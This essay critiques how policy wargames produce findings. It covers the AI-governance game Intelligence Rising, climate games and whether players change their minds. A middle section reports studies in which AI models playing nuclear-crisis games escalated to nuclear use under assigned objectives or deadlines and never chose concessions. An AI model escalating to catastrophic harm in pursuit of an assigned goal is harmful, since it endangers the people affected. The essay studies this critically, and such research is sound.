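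The study covers 43 games, but its evidence for these patterns is weaker than that sample size would suggest. Facilitators filled in a record form for only 17 of the games. About a quarter of the games also had a report to the client, and for the rest the study relies on memory. The form asked facilitators to rank eleven themes, including espionage, military threats and agreements, which probably made those themes easier to recall later. The study reports most of its findings with words like "often" and "usually" instead of counts. The three facilitators had also shared lessons with each other for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached their views independently.

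The same three people designed the game, ran it and wrote the study. They acknowledge that this meant "both explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions", and that they are alike in age, gender and academic affiliation. Early funding came from the Long Term Future Fund, then run by the Centre for Effective Altruism. Some clients paid the facilitators a fixed fee, but roughly half of the games were unpaid.

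All five conference games took place at events of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members worry about AI. Other groups mostly heard about the game by word of mouth. At least 39 games included somebody with expert knowledge of AI or its governance. Such knowledge makes the play better informed, but people who have read the same papers may act out the same story under almost any rules.

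The designers also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality. They wanted players to conclude that powerful AI might come sooner than they had thought, and a short timeline kept world politics recognisable. Avin and his co-authors say that they point out this bias in every debrief. The fast pace also limits how much governments can do between one level of AI and the next, because each gets two policy actions every two years, however quickly the technology moves. At half the speed, a government would have twice as many actions between levels, and the same players might have looked far less slow and reactive.

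### Three findings traced to their rules

One of the study's main findings is that "races are destabilising", but the designers built the game so that companies race ahead and create concerns unless governments act early. Stability falls when nobody deals with those concerns or when teams attack each other. The victory conditions give the second-place team a reason to attack, since it may lose everything if the leader deploys. The rules leave the players some freedom, because governments could spend their actions on prevention, though most didn't. But how steeply stability falls depends on how many concerns each new product brings and how much harm they do, and the designers chose both.

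The finding about treaties has a similar problem. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, and in those games the defection check usually found at least one cheat. The check privately prompts every party to consider cheating just when it matters most. It also counts a treaty as broken if a single party defects, which makes the players look less trustworthy than they may have been. Suppose four teams sign and each keeps its word 80% of the time, independently of the others. All four comply in 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of games, so at least one cheats in the other 59%. "Usually at least one defection" is therefore compatible with mostly honest players. The players can still influence the result in one important way, because the more effort they have put into verification, the harder it is to defect.

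The third finding is that American elections disrupt long-term plans while China is steadier. The rules allow the American president to be replaced every four years of game time and have no equivalent for China, so the 43 games played under them can't show that China is steadier. The players did decide what a new president would do, and the facilitators report that a change from a Democrat to a Republican usually damaged trust the most. But they also noticed that players, even American ones, were bad at switching from playing one party's president to playing the other's, so some of the disruption may have come from players struggling with an unfamiliar role.

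Several other patterns have an equally close match among the rules and rulings.

| Pattern in play | Rule or ruling that favours it |
|---|---|
| China nationalises AI companies more easily than the United States does | The American team has to pass extra checks that stand for Congress or the courts |
| Several teams reach radically transformative AI at once | The facilitator can announce the last breakthrough as an independent discovery |
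| Building up cyber power is often more destabilising than building up armies | Teams can often build cyber power in secret, while armies grow in public |
| Humanity's survival comes down to luck | The safety check is a die roll, and teams typically face one even after a treaty that nobody broke |

Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that leaving humanity's survival to a roll of the dice should be unacceptable to everyone. The sentiment is reasonable, but they chose to put the die in their game. They could defend it as representing the uncertainty that even a careful developer would have about a new system. That defence would rest on what researchers know about AI safety, and the players' experience of a bad roll would not be evidence for it.

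The same goes for the rest of the list. The United States does hold elections, and a president who tried to nationalise Microsoft would meet resistance in court. A finding that comes straight from a rule can be true, but it is only as well supported as the rule was when the designers wrote it. Playing the game another 43 times would not add to that support.

### What players did without a rule

Other results are harder to attribute to the rules. The facilitators present China and its technology company as separate teams, but their players tended to gather round one table and plan their actions together. American companies often agreed to build autonomous weapons in return for resources or favourable policy, though in some games they refused. In almost every game at least one team championed AI safety, sometimes starting halfway through. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suspect this could reflect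 the players' own views, or a cynical attempt to gain soft power.

Players also challenged the game's assumptions and rules. Many refused to believe that a single company could get rich enough to control the future, a possibility the game's designers took seriously. One participant thought computing power deserved its own rule, and the team wrote one. In the earlier version, which had a technology tree, some players ignored it and invented their own products and organisations. A facilitator who takes these objections and inventions seriously can learn what the design left out, which makes the game useful for foresight.

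It is less clear what we can learn about the world from these unprompted moves. Players representing China's government usually put a lot of effort into making AI safe, and none of the rules the facilitators list explains this. But most of the players were Europeans and Americans, many of whom were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones. Their choices show how Westerners interested in AI picture the Chinese government, and Chinese officials might see it differently.

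### One number and three policy lessons

Much can depend on a single choice by the designer, as an invented example shows. Two teams are close to building a very powerful AI system, and each can race or pause. A team that deploys first scores 10 if the system is safe, and its rival scores 4. If the system is unsafe, both teams score 0. If both teams pause, they build the system together and more carefully. The system then has a 0.9 chance of being safe, in which case each team scores 7, so each can expect 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 points.

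The game's designer chooses *p*, the probability that a system built in a race is safe. A team that races while its rival pauses is sure to finish first, so its expected payoff is 10*p* and its rival's is 4*p*. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so each team's expected payoff is the average of 10*p* and 4*p*, which is 7*p*.

| Chance that a rushed system is safe (*p*) | Both pause | Race while the rival pauses | Both race | Lesson players would draw |
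|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 3.5 | Build trust, and the pause will hold |
| 0.7 | 6.3 | 7.0 | 4.9 | Enforce the pause, because each side gains by breaking it |
| 0.95 | 6.3 | 9.5 | 6.65 | Don't pause |

At 0.5, a team that trusts its rival has no reason to cheat, since racing would lower its expected score from 6.3 to 5. But a team that expects its rival to race would get 2 points by pausing and 3.5 by racing, so it will race too. Players would come away from this game favouring hotlines, shared research and early talks.

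At 0.7, trust isn't enough, because each team would rather race if the other pauses. If both race, they end up with 4.9 instead of 6.3. To prevent this, the players need inspections, or a penalty that takes more than 0.7 points on average from a team that cheats. At 0.95, the teams score higher when both race than when both pause, so a treaty to pause would lower their scores.

The players are equally sensible in all three games. The result first changes at *p* = 0.63, where 10*p* equals 6.3, and changes again at *p* = 0.9, where 7*p* equals 6.3. Two designers who pick values as close as 0.6 and 0.66 would therefore teach their players different things about treaties. Lowering the prize for finishing first from 10 points to 8 has a similar effect. At *p* = 0.7, a team that breaks the pause would then expect only 5.6 points, so the pause holds again.

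Nobody knows the value of *p* for a technology that doesn't exist yet. In the game that ended in 2035, the facilitator told players that sources put a new system's chance of being safe anywhere from 25% to 75%. In the invented example, values in that range lead to two of the three lessons. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising also differed in how they decided whether an advanced system was safe, so two groups of players could have faced different odds without knowing it.

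### When AI players get a goal

AI players make it much easier to change one rule and keep everything else the same. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a small experiment of this kind. League and Dawson are analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. In their game, two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, face a military crisis over a border.

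In the first version, the AI players set their own aims. They held nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons (smaller ones for use in battle), and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, Red had an explicit objective to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear weapons were soon in use.

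The objective may well have been the cause, but League and Dawson are cautious about saying so. They ran each version only a few times, and *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier research in which running a crisis prompt again changed what AI models decided, so a few runs can differ by chance. The result may also depend on how the objective was worded. An instruction to win the dispute on Red's terms all but rules out compromise, while an equally explicit instruction to settle it with the least loss might not have.

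Researchers disagree about why AI players escalate. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) point to the texts that models learn from. The classics of nuclear strategy are full of threats and resolve, while much less has been written about ending a nuclear crisis. Others look for the cause in the models themselves. League and Dawson propose an experiment that could help settle the question. It would test one model on four versions of one scenario, varying whether players write their own moves or choose from a menu, and whether they set their own goals or receive them. They think a few hundred runs would be enough. If nuclear use appeared only in the versions with assigned goals, it would suggest that earlier studies had measured the effects of their own rules.

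*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) gives another reason to suspect that the rules affect the result. Payne had three AI models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, nine open-ended and twelve with a deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with deadlines. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne notes that the deadlines came with different crises, so the stories may account for some of the change. Still, a losing player who knows that the next turn is the last has little left to protect, as does a team in the final turn of Intelligence Rising.

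One of Payne's rules affected the result more directly by occasionally replacing a player's move with a more aggressive one, to represent an accident or a misunderstood order. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, twice because of this rule. From the totals alone, both of those would look like GPT-5.2's choice, although it had chosen a less extreme move each time.

The menu in Payne's game also included eight concessions, from a minor one to complete surrender, and no model ever chose any of them. As with the offer to delay deployment in Intelligence Rising, making an option available did not mean that any player would take it. Such a refusal is better evidence about the players than the accidental wars are, though it may also depend on what the scoring rewards.

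*Age of LLM* (2026) reports 54 matches between AI models in a strategy game whose rules changed over time. All 18 matches under the oldest rules ended in a nuclear victory, compared with 78% of the 36 later ones. The comparison wasn't controlled, but the nuclear route stayed dominant throughout, so the rule changes seem to have mattered less here than the objective did in League and Dawson's game.

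None of these results carries over directly to human players. Panda and Reddie insist that games between language models produce data about language models. A human minister might refuse an order to win a border dispute whatever the consequences, or quietly reinterpret it. But designers of human games also give players objectives, often on a card that takes two minutes to read. These experiments give designers a good reason to find out what happens when players aren't given objectives.

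### The same move before a different referee

Rules leave a lot for the referee to decide, particularly in a game where players write their own actions. An AI referee, unlike a human one, can judge the same action again with no memory of its first ruling. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, used this to measure how much depends on the referee alone.

The study uses 378 player actions from nine games about an incident in July 2026, when AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For each action, the player states the odds of success and gives arguments for and against. The referee uses these to set a target for the roll of a twenty-sided die, which determines whether the action succeeds. Epstein kept every action and die roll the same and changed only the referee.

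In one case a player claimed a 60% chance of success. Under the rulebook, that meant a target of 9, and the player's arguments added 2 to the roll. The die showed 10, for a total of 12, so the action succeeded. Epstein then gave the same action and roll to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and let it set its own target. Gemini set the target at 12 and added nothing to the roll, so the action failed.

Epstein compared semi-rigid adjudication, in which an AI model could adjust the rulebook's figures, with free adjudication, in which it set them itself. When the same model ruled on the same actions a second time, 3–6% of outcomes changed under semi-rigid adjudication and 14–16% under free adjudication. Switching to another company's model raised these rates by only about 3 percentage points, a difference too small for nine games to establish. The referee's freedom therefore affected its consistency more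 than the choice between the two models did.

A panel of four AI referees reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 results, or about one in nine. Because 24 failures became successes and 16 successes became failures, the total number of successes rose by only eight. An organiser who used the totals to check whether the panel was too strict or too lenient would have found almost no difference.

Epstein then asked which of the exercise's published findings would hold if the games were refereed again. The finding that players adopt a condition on releasing future AI agents depends on 190 rulings. It appeared in all nine games under every referee, except in one repeat, when it appeared in eight. The finding that a new generation of agents takes up its predecessors' work depends on only 15 rulings. It appeared in six games under the published rules and in six to nine under other referees, and the number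 changed every time the same referee repeated the rulings.

Epstein can show how often rulings changed but not which were right, because the exercise has no correct answers. The players followed a script and couldn't respond to a surprising ruling. The AI referees knew less about the state of the game than a human umpire would, and human umpires may be more or less consistent. The game also comes from Epstein's own organisation, the Long Game Project. Even so, counting the rulings a finding depends on is a useful test for games with human referees too.

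In Intelligence Rising, facilitators judge free-text actions on the spot, with some help from the power scores. The claim that teams spy on one another depends on many actions across 43 games, so a few odd rulings would hardly affect it. But a claim about how the world ends depends on far fewer actions, and sometimes on a single safety check whose odds the facilitator set a minute earlier.

Referees can also push a whole game in one direction. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns about games in which a language model both plays and adjudicates, because the model's output then determines both what a player attempts and what happens in the simulated world. The rulings alone can make a crisis worse. Matlin argues that no such game should inform policy until someone has made a case for its safety that outsiders can audit. Most games with human referees would also fail this demanding standard.

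### What designers can do about it

The simplest remedy is to vary the numbers. The designer of the two-team example could run it at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.95 and report the values at which the players' behaviour changed. An official could then compare those values with what safety researchers believe, instead of having to treat one group's treaty as a lesson about treaties in general.

With human players, this soon takes more games than a team can easily run. Suppose a team ran 40 games, half with American elections and half without. If agreements collapsed in 16 of the 20 games with elections and in 8 of the 20 without, luck would be an unlikely explanation. If the numbers were 12 and 8, the difference could easily be luck. The Intelligence Rising team reports only slightly more than 40 games over four years. A sensible compromise is to run hundreds of versions with AI players first, see which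 rules affect the result, and then test those rules with people. The AI games alone would not settle which rules matter, since people may react to a rule that AI players ignore.

Replaying a single turn takes far less work. After the debrief, facilitators could change the odds of the safety check and ask each team what it would do now.

The military handbooks that Epstein draws on recommend rotating adjudicators and recording the reason for each ruling. Mouat, a wargamer whose advice Epstein also uses, has everyone in the room estimate the odds privately and reveal their estimates at the same time. This would stop a senior official from setting the odds for the whole table by speaking first. A group of fewer than about twenty uses the middle estimate, which limits the influence of anyone with extreme views.

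A panel can't correct a bias that all its members share. League and Dawson compare running the same AI model many times to weighing meat repeatedly with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which makes the reading more precise but still wrong. Facilitators may also share a bias if earlier facilitators recruited them through their own professional networks. Disagreement within a panel doesn't reliably show which rulings are doubtful, either. In Epstein's test, the result was no more likely to differ from the rulebook's when the four referees' opinions varied widely than when they were close.

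Gruetzemacher and colleagues have already published some of the rules in their table of patterns and game mechanics, which most of the criticisms above rely on. They could add the odds that each facilitator used and the number of rulings behind each finding. Players who know the exact odds beforehand may base their decisions on them instead of on their roles, so the best time to share the odds is probably at the start of the debrief.

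The facilitators also ask for AI games by teams in other parts of the world, so that people can compare the lessons. Such games would be most informative if their designers disagreed with those of Intelligence Rising. The new designers might give China its own struggles over who leads, put a start-up in the lead, or assume that treaties between rivals usually hold. If players still broke their treaties in a game built on that last assumption, it would be much harder to attribute the result to the designer.

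## Whether players change their minds, and in which direction

A designer's choice of one number can decide which lesson a game teaches, but the lesson matters only if players retain it after the game. Researchers have tried to measure whether they do, mostly with climate games. Their results depend heavily on the method and on whether they measure players' knowledge of a risk, their worry about it, or their support for a particular policy to deal with it. Someone could learn from the invented virus game how quickly infections multiply, feel no more worried than before, and still oppose closing the border.

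### What each method can show

The easiest method is a questionnaire after the game. Faranda, Taligrot and colleagues (2026) used one to evaluate *ClimarisQ*, a web and phone game in which the player sets climate policy and tries to keep ecology, money and popularity above zero. The 77 people who answered rated its scientific content about 4.4 out of 5, and most said it had not substantially changed their everyday lives. Designers can use answers like these to learn whether people liked and trusted a game, but, like the survey after the Kyoto council game, they can't show that anybody's opinion changed. Faranda and colleagues, who designed the game, acknowledge that they measured only what players felt they had learned.

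Surveying players before and after a game can show that their views changed, but not why. Many sessions begin with a talk on the science, and the talk alone might have the same effect. The first survey may also prompt people to think about the subject.

Researchers can deal with these problems by randomly assigning people to play or not to play. If the people who don't play do nothing instead, the comparison measures the effect of the whole afternoon, including the talk. To find out what playing adds, researchers have to give them the same information in another form, such as a lecture or a leaflet.

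Even a randomised comparison can have two further problems. The first is self-selection. People who accept an invitation to a climate game tend to care about the climate already, so they have little room to become more concerned, and researchers can learn little from their reactions about people who would have declined. The second is that players may want to please the facilitator. After three hours with a friendly facilitator, a player can usually guess which answer the facilitator would like. Researchers can reduce this second problem by asking again months later, or by asking questions that have a right answer.

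### Tipping points and the luck of the dice

The team behind Tipping Point Negotiations, in which players act as climate diplomats, surveyed people before and after its workshops in 2018 and 2019. The team expected players to become more concerned about tipping points, to see them as more serious, to feel that they were closer (in time, to their own country or to their personal lives), and to think it more likely that the world was already passing them. Of the 84 participants, 42 completed both surveys, and more than half of those 42 were scientists.

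| What players rated | Scale | Before | After | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern about tipping points | 1–5 | 4.46 | 4.62 | No |
| Seriousness of the risk | 1–5 | 4.50 | 4.55 | No |
| Risk to their own lives | 1–5 | 3.51 | 3.61 | No |
| Delay before the loss of coral reefs has effects | 1–3 | 1.28 | 1.15 | No |
| Delay before the shift of the northern forests has effects | 1–3 | 1.55 | 1.87 | Yes |
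| Likelihood now of passing the coral reef tipping point | 1–7 | 5.50 | 6.41 | Yes |
| Likelihood now of losing Arctic summer sea ice | 1–7 | 5.47 | 4.91 | Yes |

Only the result for the reefs was both significant and in the direction the team expected. The share of players who thought it virtually certain that the reefs were passing their tipping point rose from 13% to 53%. This looks like a gain in knowledge, at least judged by the science the team presented. But both the game and the talk before it presented the reefs as already lost, so the survey can't separate their effects.

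The sea ice result is stranger, because players came out thinking the loss of the ice less likely even though the chance of it rose during every session. The team suggests this happened because the ice disappeared in fewer than half of the workshops. If so, players treated a lucky roll of the dice as evidence about the real Arctic. A more flattering explanation is that players who lowered their estimates were moving towards the designers' figure, which put the chance of losing the ice in 2018 below 10%. Comparing the sessions in which the ice melted with those in which it survived could help settle this, but 42 people are too few to split that way.

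Players' written answers showed hardly any change in how worried they were. In the discussions after the game, however, most of those who spoke about their worry said they had become more concerned, and many said "much more". Some talked about their children or home towns. The story-writing exercise seems to have affected players most, because it made them imagine particular people living with the damage.

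The team gives two good reasons why the survey results didn't match the players' comments. About 85% of players had already rated their concern in the top two categories before the game, which left little room for an increase. The players who commented were also not quite the same people who completed both surveys. The team therefore trusts the comments over the survey results and concludes that the game made tipping points feel closer.

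That conclusion gives the comments too much weight. Facilitators asked players as a group, straight after an emotional exercise, whether they were now more concerned or less. Answering "less" in front of the organisers takes some courage, and players who felt unmoved could keep quiet. The comments are good evidence that the game affected some players strongly, but not that it affected most of them.

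*Serious gaming for climate tipping points*, a student thesis about the same game, reports that players' concern did increase, but it found no change in their sense of efficacy, or belief that they could influence what happens. This combination should worry a designer who wants diplomats to act, since a concerned delegate who thinks her efforts are useless may well turn to another subject.

### World Climate: larger numbers, no comparison group

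Far more people have played World Climate, an older game with a similar structure. Players represent six countries or blocs at the UN climate talks and have to agree on a deal that keeps warming well below 2°C. A computer model called C-ROADS calculates how their pledges would affect the climate by 2100. In the organisers' experience, the first round of pledges always falls short, so the players negotiate again. More than 42,000 people took part between August 2015 and May 2018, and the game is an official resource for schools in France, Germany and South Korea.

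*Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* (Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues, 2018) covers 39 sessions with 2,042 participants, about 42% of whom gave usable answers both before and after the game. The table shows average scores on a scale from zero to one. The effect size is the change divided by the typical spread of people's answers, and the researchers count 0.3 as small and 0.5 as medium.

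| Measure | All players | Effect size | Americans who favour regulating markets | Americans who oppose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows that humans cause climate change | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.86 → 0.91 | 0.65 → 0.82 |
| Knows the likely impacts | 0.89 → 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.91 → 0.94 | 0.88 → 0.92 |
| Understands how carbon dioxide builds up | 0.33 → 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.50 → 0.64 | 0.30 → 0.52 |
| Sense of urgency | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.76 → 0.80 | 0.70 → 0.77 |
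| Hope | 0.61 → 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.55 → 0.59 | 0.62 → 0.65 |
| Intention to act | 0.81 → 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.83 → 0.87 | 0.79 → 0.84 |

The third row is the best evidence of learning in the study. Carbon dioxide in the air would keep rising even if the world stopped increasing its emissions, because emissions were about twice as large as what land and sea removed. Many people think it would level off. Players often discovered this mistake when their pledges cut emissions slightly and the carbon dioxide on the screen kept going up. The share who understood the point rose from a third to a half. Wanting to please doesn't help anyone get this question right. Half the players still got it wrong, though, after a session in which facilitators usually explained it.

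Players also became modestly more worried. Rooney-Varga and colleagues found that players whose sense of urgency and hope grew most also had the largest gains in their intention to act and their desire to learn more. Gains in knowledge were not linked to gains in intention or desire to learn. This supports treating knowledge and worry separately, and it gives campaigners a reason to design games for feelings over facts. However, the link is only a correlation, and all the answers came from the same questionnaire, so a player in an enthusiastic mood may rate both urgency and intention higher.

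The study measured little about policy. One question on intentions asked whether people would take political action in support of climate policy, without naming a policy. A player could answer yes while thinking of a carbon tax, new nuclear power or subsidies for electric cars, so the results can't show that World Climate builds support for any of them.

### Players who disagreed at the start

Of the American players, 40% opposed government regulation of free markets. Like the other players, they learned from the game and were more worried after it. Before the game, they were 21 percentage points less likely than supporters of regulation to say that humans cause climate change, and afterwards the gap was 9 points.

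Rooney-Varga and colleagues report that the two groups no longer differed significantly in knowledge, urgency or intention after the game. This holds under the strict significance threshold they used because they ran 104 statistical tests. Under the usual threshold, the groups still differed on urgency and on all three measures of knowledge. The game narrowed the gap but did not close it, which is still a notable result for a session of up to three hours.

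Self-selection doesn't explain the gains. About 44% of the participants had to play for a course unrelated to climate change, and their scores rose about as much as the volunteers' did. But players may still have given the answers they thought were wanted, and most took the second survey within minutes or days of the game.

The results by initial urgency score need more caution. The third of players with the lowest scores at the start rose from 0.59 to 0.69, while the top third slipped from 0.88 to 0.87. The researchers conclude that the game works best on people who begin with little interest, and that the others had no room to rise. But part of this pattern would appear even if the game did nothing. People's answers vary from day to day, so the lowest scorers will include some people who happened to score below their usual level and would score higher the next time anyway. A group that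 answered both surveys without playing would show how much of the rise comes from this variation. The result for opponents of regulation is less affected, because the researchers grouped those players by their politics and not by their urgency scores.

After earlier research on World Climate players' knowledge and worry, Rooney-Varga, Hensel and colleagues examined players' values in *Building Consensus for Ambitious Climate Action Through the World Climate Simulation* (2021). They distinguish people who favour individual freedom, competition and clear hierarchies from people who favour equality and interdependence. Players who started in the first group moved substantially towards the second. The team suggests that such games may help to reduce polarisation, though some parents of the schoolchildren who play World Climate might view this shift less favourably.

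The 2018 study also left open whether players did what they said they would. The team has since turned to a newer game, the Climate Action Simulation, in which players choose energy and climate policies. The resulting paper is titled *Interactive Role-Play with Climate Policy Simulation Can Motivate Evidence-Based Climate Action* (2025). Climate Interactive, the organisation that promotes the game, announced the paper under the headline *New Study: Interactive Simulations Drive Real-World Action*, which replaces the more careful "can motivate" with "drive".

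### A random sample of Swiss residents

Researchers in Switzerland ran a much harder test. They built Ensured Energy, an online game in which the player manages the national energy supply until 2050. In each of ten turns, she has to provide enough energy for summer and winter. She can build power plants, import energy or propose policies that the public may reject, and she faces random events such as cold spells. The team put the game in the middle of a survey and invited 6,000 people, chosen at random from the official population register, to take part (Simpson, Jones and colleagues, 2025, *Ensured Energy*).

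All respondents first answered questions about their attitudes. The researchers then divided 2,024 of them at random into two groups, balanced by age, gender, language and sense of efficacy. One group was invited to play before the second half of the survey, while the other could play only after finishing it. Nobody received the game's information in a leaflet, so the experiment couldn't have shown that a game works better than a leaflet.

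Brückmann, El-Ajou and Stadelmann-Steffen (2026) report the results of this experiment, which they had registered in advance, in *When citizens and researchers learn from a serious game*. Overall, the game had no significant effect on people's faith in their own or society's ability to advance the energy transition, and no significant general effect on their support for policies. Advance registration makes these results more credible because it stops researchers from searching through many outcomes and presenting the ones that happened to change.

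The simplest explanation is that most people didn't play. About a quarter of the invited group got through at least seven of the ten turns. Suppose the game raised a score by 0.4 among people who played it properly, close to the effect on urgency in World Climate. Averaged over the whole invited group, the effect would shrink to 0.1, which is easy to miss even in a survey of this size. The game also didn't run on smartphones, which shut out some people who tried to open it.

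More people also dropped out of the group with the game. The second half of the survey had 751 respondents from that group and 1,007 from the group without the game. If the groups started out equal in size, about a quarter of the first group dropped out, while nearly everyone in the second finished. Simpson and colleagues say that the game deterred relatively few people, but if those who gave up were mostly people with little interest in energy, the remaining players would have looked keener than the other group even if the game had no effect.

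The players who stayed with the game had a median age of 40, compared with 51 for the rest. They were also somewhat more likely to be on the political left and worried about the climate. Simpson and colleagues point out that many of these differences were small and that the game reached well beyond young men, but they concede that it probably missed the people who would have gained most from it. Organisers of World Climate avoided this problem in schools by making attendance compulsory, but a government can't require voters to attend.

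Brückmann and colleagues did find one change in opinion. Support for expanding specific energy sources shifted in line with the game's implications. So a game may change which energy sources people want to expand, even if it doesn't make them more confident or more favourable to climate policy in general.

That would be welcome if the game's implications are right. Its energy model draws on official Swiss statistics, and a player who runs short of electricity every winter has learned about a real problem. Other implications come from rules that people could reasonably dispute. A new wind park takes two turns (about six years) to build, and a reservoir takes about eighteen years. A policy to allow more solar power in the Alps starts with an 80% chance of public acceptance, compared with 50% for a change in the rules on wind parks. New nuclear reactors are unavailable because Switzerland has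 decided against them, although players are asked halfway through what they think about bringing nuclear power back.

These details matter more in Switzerland than elsewhere because Swiss citizens vote directly on energy laws and can block projects. The Swiss Federal Office of Energy supported the research, and Simpson and colleagues describe a lack of public acceptance as a main obstacle to the transition. They wanted to inform people and record their preferences, and they gave players no single best solution. Even so, if a state-funded game changes how voters feel about wind or solar power, people should be able to challenge the construction times it uses before a referendum.

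The Swiss result is also a reason to be cautious about more positive ones. Faranda and colleagues cite a review of 46 studies of climate adaptation games, which found overwhelmingly positive outcomes. Counting favourable studies doesn't show how large the effects are. A meta-analysis, which pools the measured effects of many studies, can estimate their size, but it can't remove a bias that the studies share. If most of the studies question volunteers straight after play, the pooled figure will be very precise but will mainly reflect what volunteers say at that point.

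### What designers intended and what players noticed

Most of these studies test whether players changed. A simpler question is whether they noticed the designers' message. Sillanpää, Mauro and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *A collaborative adaptation game for promoting climate action*, which covers Minions of Disruptions, a board game from the Dutch non-profit Day of Adaptation. Teams of three or four protect a community or an organisation against a growing number of climate disruptions, with occasional prompts to share real-life experiences.

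The researchers interviewed five of the people who designed or ran the game and listed ten intentions behind it. They then compared the list with what players had written in surveys after 18 events between 2019 and 2022. The game conveyed teamwork and team building very well. But the time pressure got in the way of the discussion that the designers also wanted, because players rushing to remove the next disruption have little patience for colleagues' stories about problems such as a flooded warehouse.

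This is useful for improving a game, and few designers do it. But a player may recognize that a game is about cooperation and still believe that her employer should look after itself. She may also absorb an assumption without noticing it, as critics of policy games fear.

### Learning or persuasion

If a well-designed study shows that players moved towards the designers' view, critics will call the change persuasion and designers will call it learning. Which it is depends on why the players changed their minds. Players learn when they change their minds for reasons that bear on whether a claim is true. If the game would have changed their minds just as much had the claim been false, it merely persuaded them.

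John Sterman, one of the researchers behind World Climate, makes a good case that players learn from the game. Its briefing papers don't specify what to pledge, and players can change some of the model's assumptions, such as how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. He and his co-authors write, in a passage quoted by MIT Sloan, that the game lets people "learn and feel for themselves". His case is convincing for the build-up of carbon dioxide, because anyone can check the reasoning by watching a bath, where the water rises as long as it runs in faster than it drains.

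It is less convincing for some other lessons. MIT Sloan says players realise that deeper emissions cuts are in their own country's interest, but whether that holds for a particular country depends on what the cuts would cost it and what other countries do. The feedback that Rooney-Varga and colleagues describe is mainly about the climate, including temperature, sea level and ocean acidity. Players choose their own pledges, towards a target that the organisers have set. The team says that participants in its newer game, *The Climate Action Simulation*, gain an understanding of the scale and urgency of climate action. By that standard, a player who concluded after careful play that climate action was less urgent than she had thought would presumably count as a failure.

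The shift in values is even harder to describe as learning, because the physics of carbon dioxide doesn't imply that people should care more about equality. A defender of the game could reply that players watched separate national decisions fail to solve a shared problem, which is a reason to value interdependence. That lesson, however, depends on how well the game represents real negotiations.

Researchers could tell the two apart by giving players different rules. In the invented game from earlier, two teams can race to build a powerful AI system or agree to pause. Half the players get a version in which a rushed system has a 50% chance of being safe, and half get one in which the chance is 95%. Before play, half of each group supports a real-world treaty. Afterwards, the researchers ask about the treaty again. They also ask everyone what they would recommend if the chance were 50% and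 if it were 95%.

| Support for a real treaty after the 50% version | After the 95% version | Answers to the "what if" questions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | Each group defends its own version's lesson in both cases | Players absorbed the conclusion |
| 70% | 30% | Both groups favour a pause at 50% and racing at 95% | Players understood the argument but adopted the designer's number |
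| 70% | 70% | Both groups favour a pause in both cases | Something common to both versions, such as meeting the other team or pleasing the organisers |
| 50% | 50% | Both groups favour a pause at 50% and racing at 95% | Players learned how the argument works and kept their own view of the odds |

The last row would be a success for foresight, because players would have learned what their disagreement depends on. It would look like a failure in an ordinary survey, because average support for the treaty didn't move. A campaigner would prefer one of the rows with 70%, and might not care which.

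One objection is that half the players get a version that the organisers consider wrong. That would be hard to justify for a settled question, such as whether carbon dioxide warms the planet, but easier where experts disagree, provided that the facilitator shows everyone both versions in the debrief. The Swiss team took a small step in this direction by asking some players to secure the energy supply and others to also manage the switch to renewables, although this changed the players' instructions and not the model.

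### What AI games have measured

Most of the evidence about AI games comes from the people who run them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues believe that Intelligence Rising has effectively exposed players to the complexities and uncertainties of governing AI. They are experienced observers, and a facilitator may notice hesitation or surprise that would not show up in a questionnaire. But they designed the game partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so they have a strong reason to notice players who became more aware. They also announced a separate evaluation by Mani and colleagues of the game's effect on players.

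Any such evaluation must deal with the same problems as the climate studies. Many of Intelligence Rising's players already worked on AI risk or were training to, so they may have had as little room to become more worried as the climate scientists at the tipping point workshops. The facilitators also noticed that players arrived knowing more about AI safety in later years, which overlapped with the release of ChatGPT and the publicity that followed. Someone comparing the players of 2024 with those of 2020 could easily mistake the effect of news coverage for an effect of the game.

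The facilitators' own change of mind is well documented. They write that after 43 games they are significantly more concerned about the consequences of an AI race, particularly the danger of a military conflict. They have also become more willing to accept that China might win such a race, especially if an agreement guaranteed the autonomy of Western countries. They came to see a mutual guarantee of autonomy, covering democratic and non-democratic governments, as critical to success.

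The game therefore worked as foresight for its own organisers, but it is hard to say how much they learned and how much it merely persuaded them. Their greater fear of races matches rules they wrote themselves. If even the designers found repeated play persuasive, a minister who plays once and never sees the rules could probably be persuaded too. But their softer view of a Chinese victory doesn't follow from any rule they list, and it isn't an obvious conclusion for Western researchers to want, so it is more likely to be something they learned from the players.

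Measuring learning is also harder for AI than for climate change. A survey can test whether players know which companies build the most capable models or what an export control does, but it can't grade their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, because nobody knows the right figure. Players who raise their estimate from 5% to 20% after a game have become more worried, but whether they are better informed depends on the reasons they can give. An evaluator could ask for those reasons a few months later and count how many cite evidence from outside the game and how many cite events on the final turn.

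## Whether what games find matches later events

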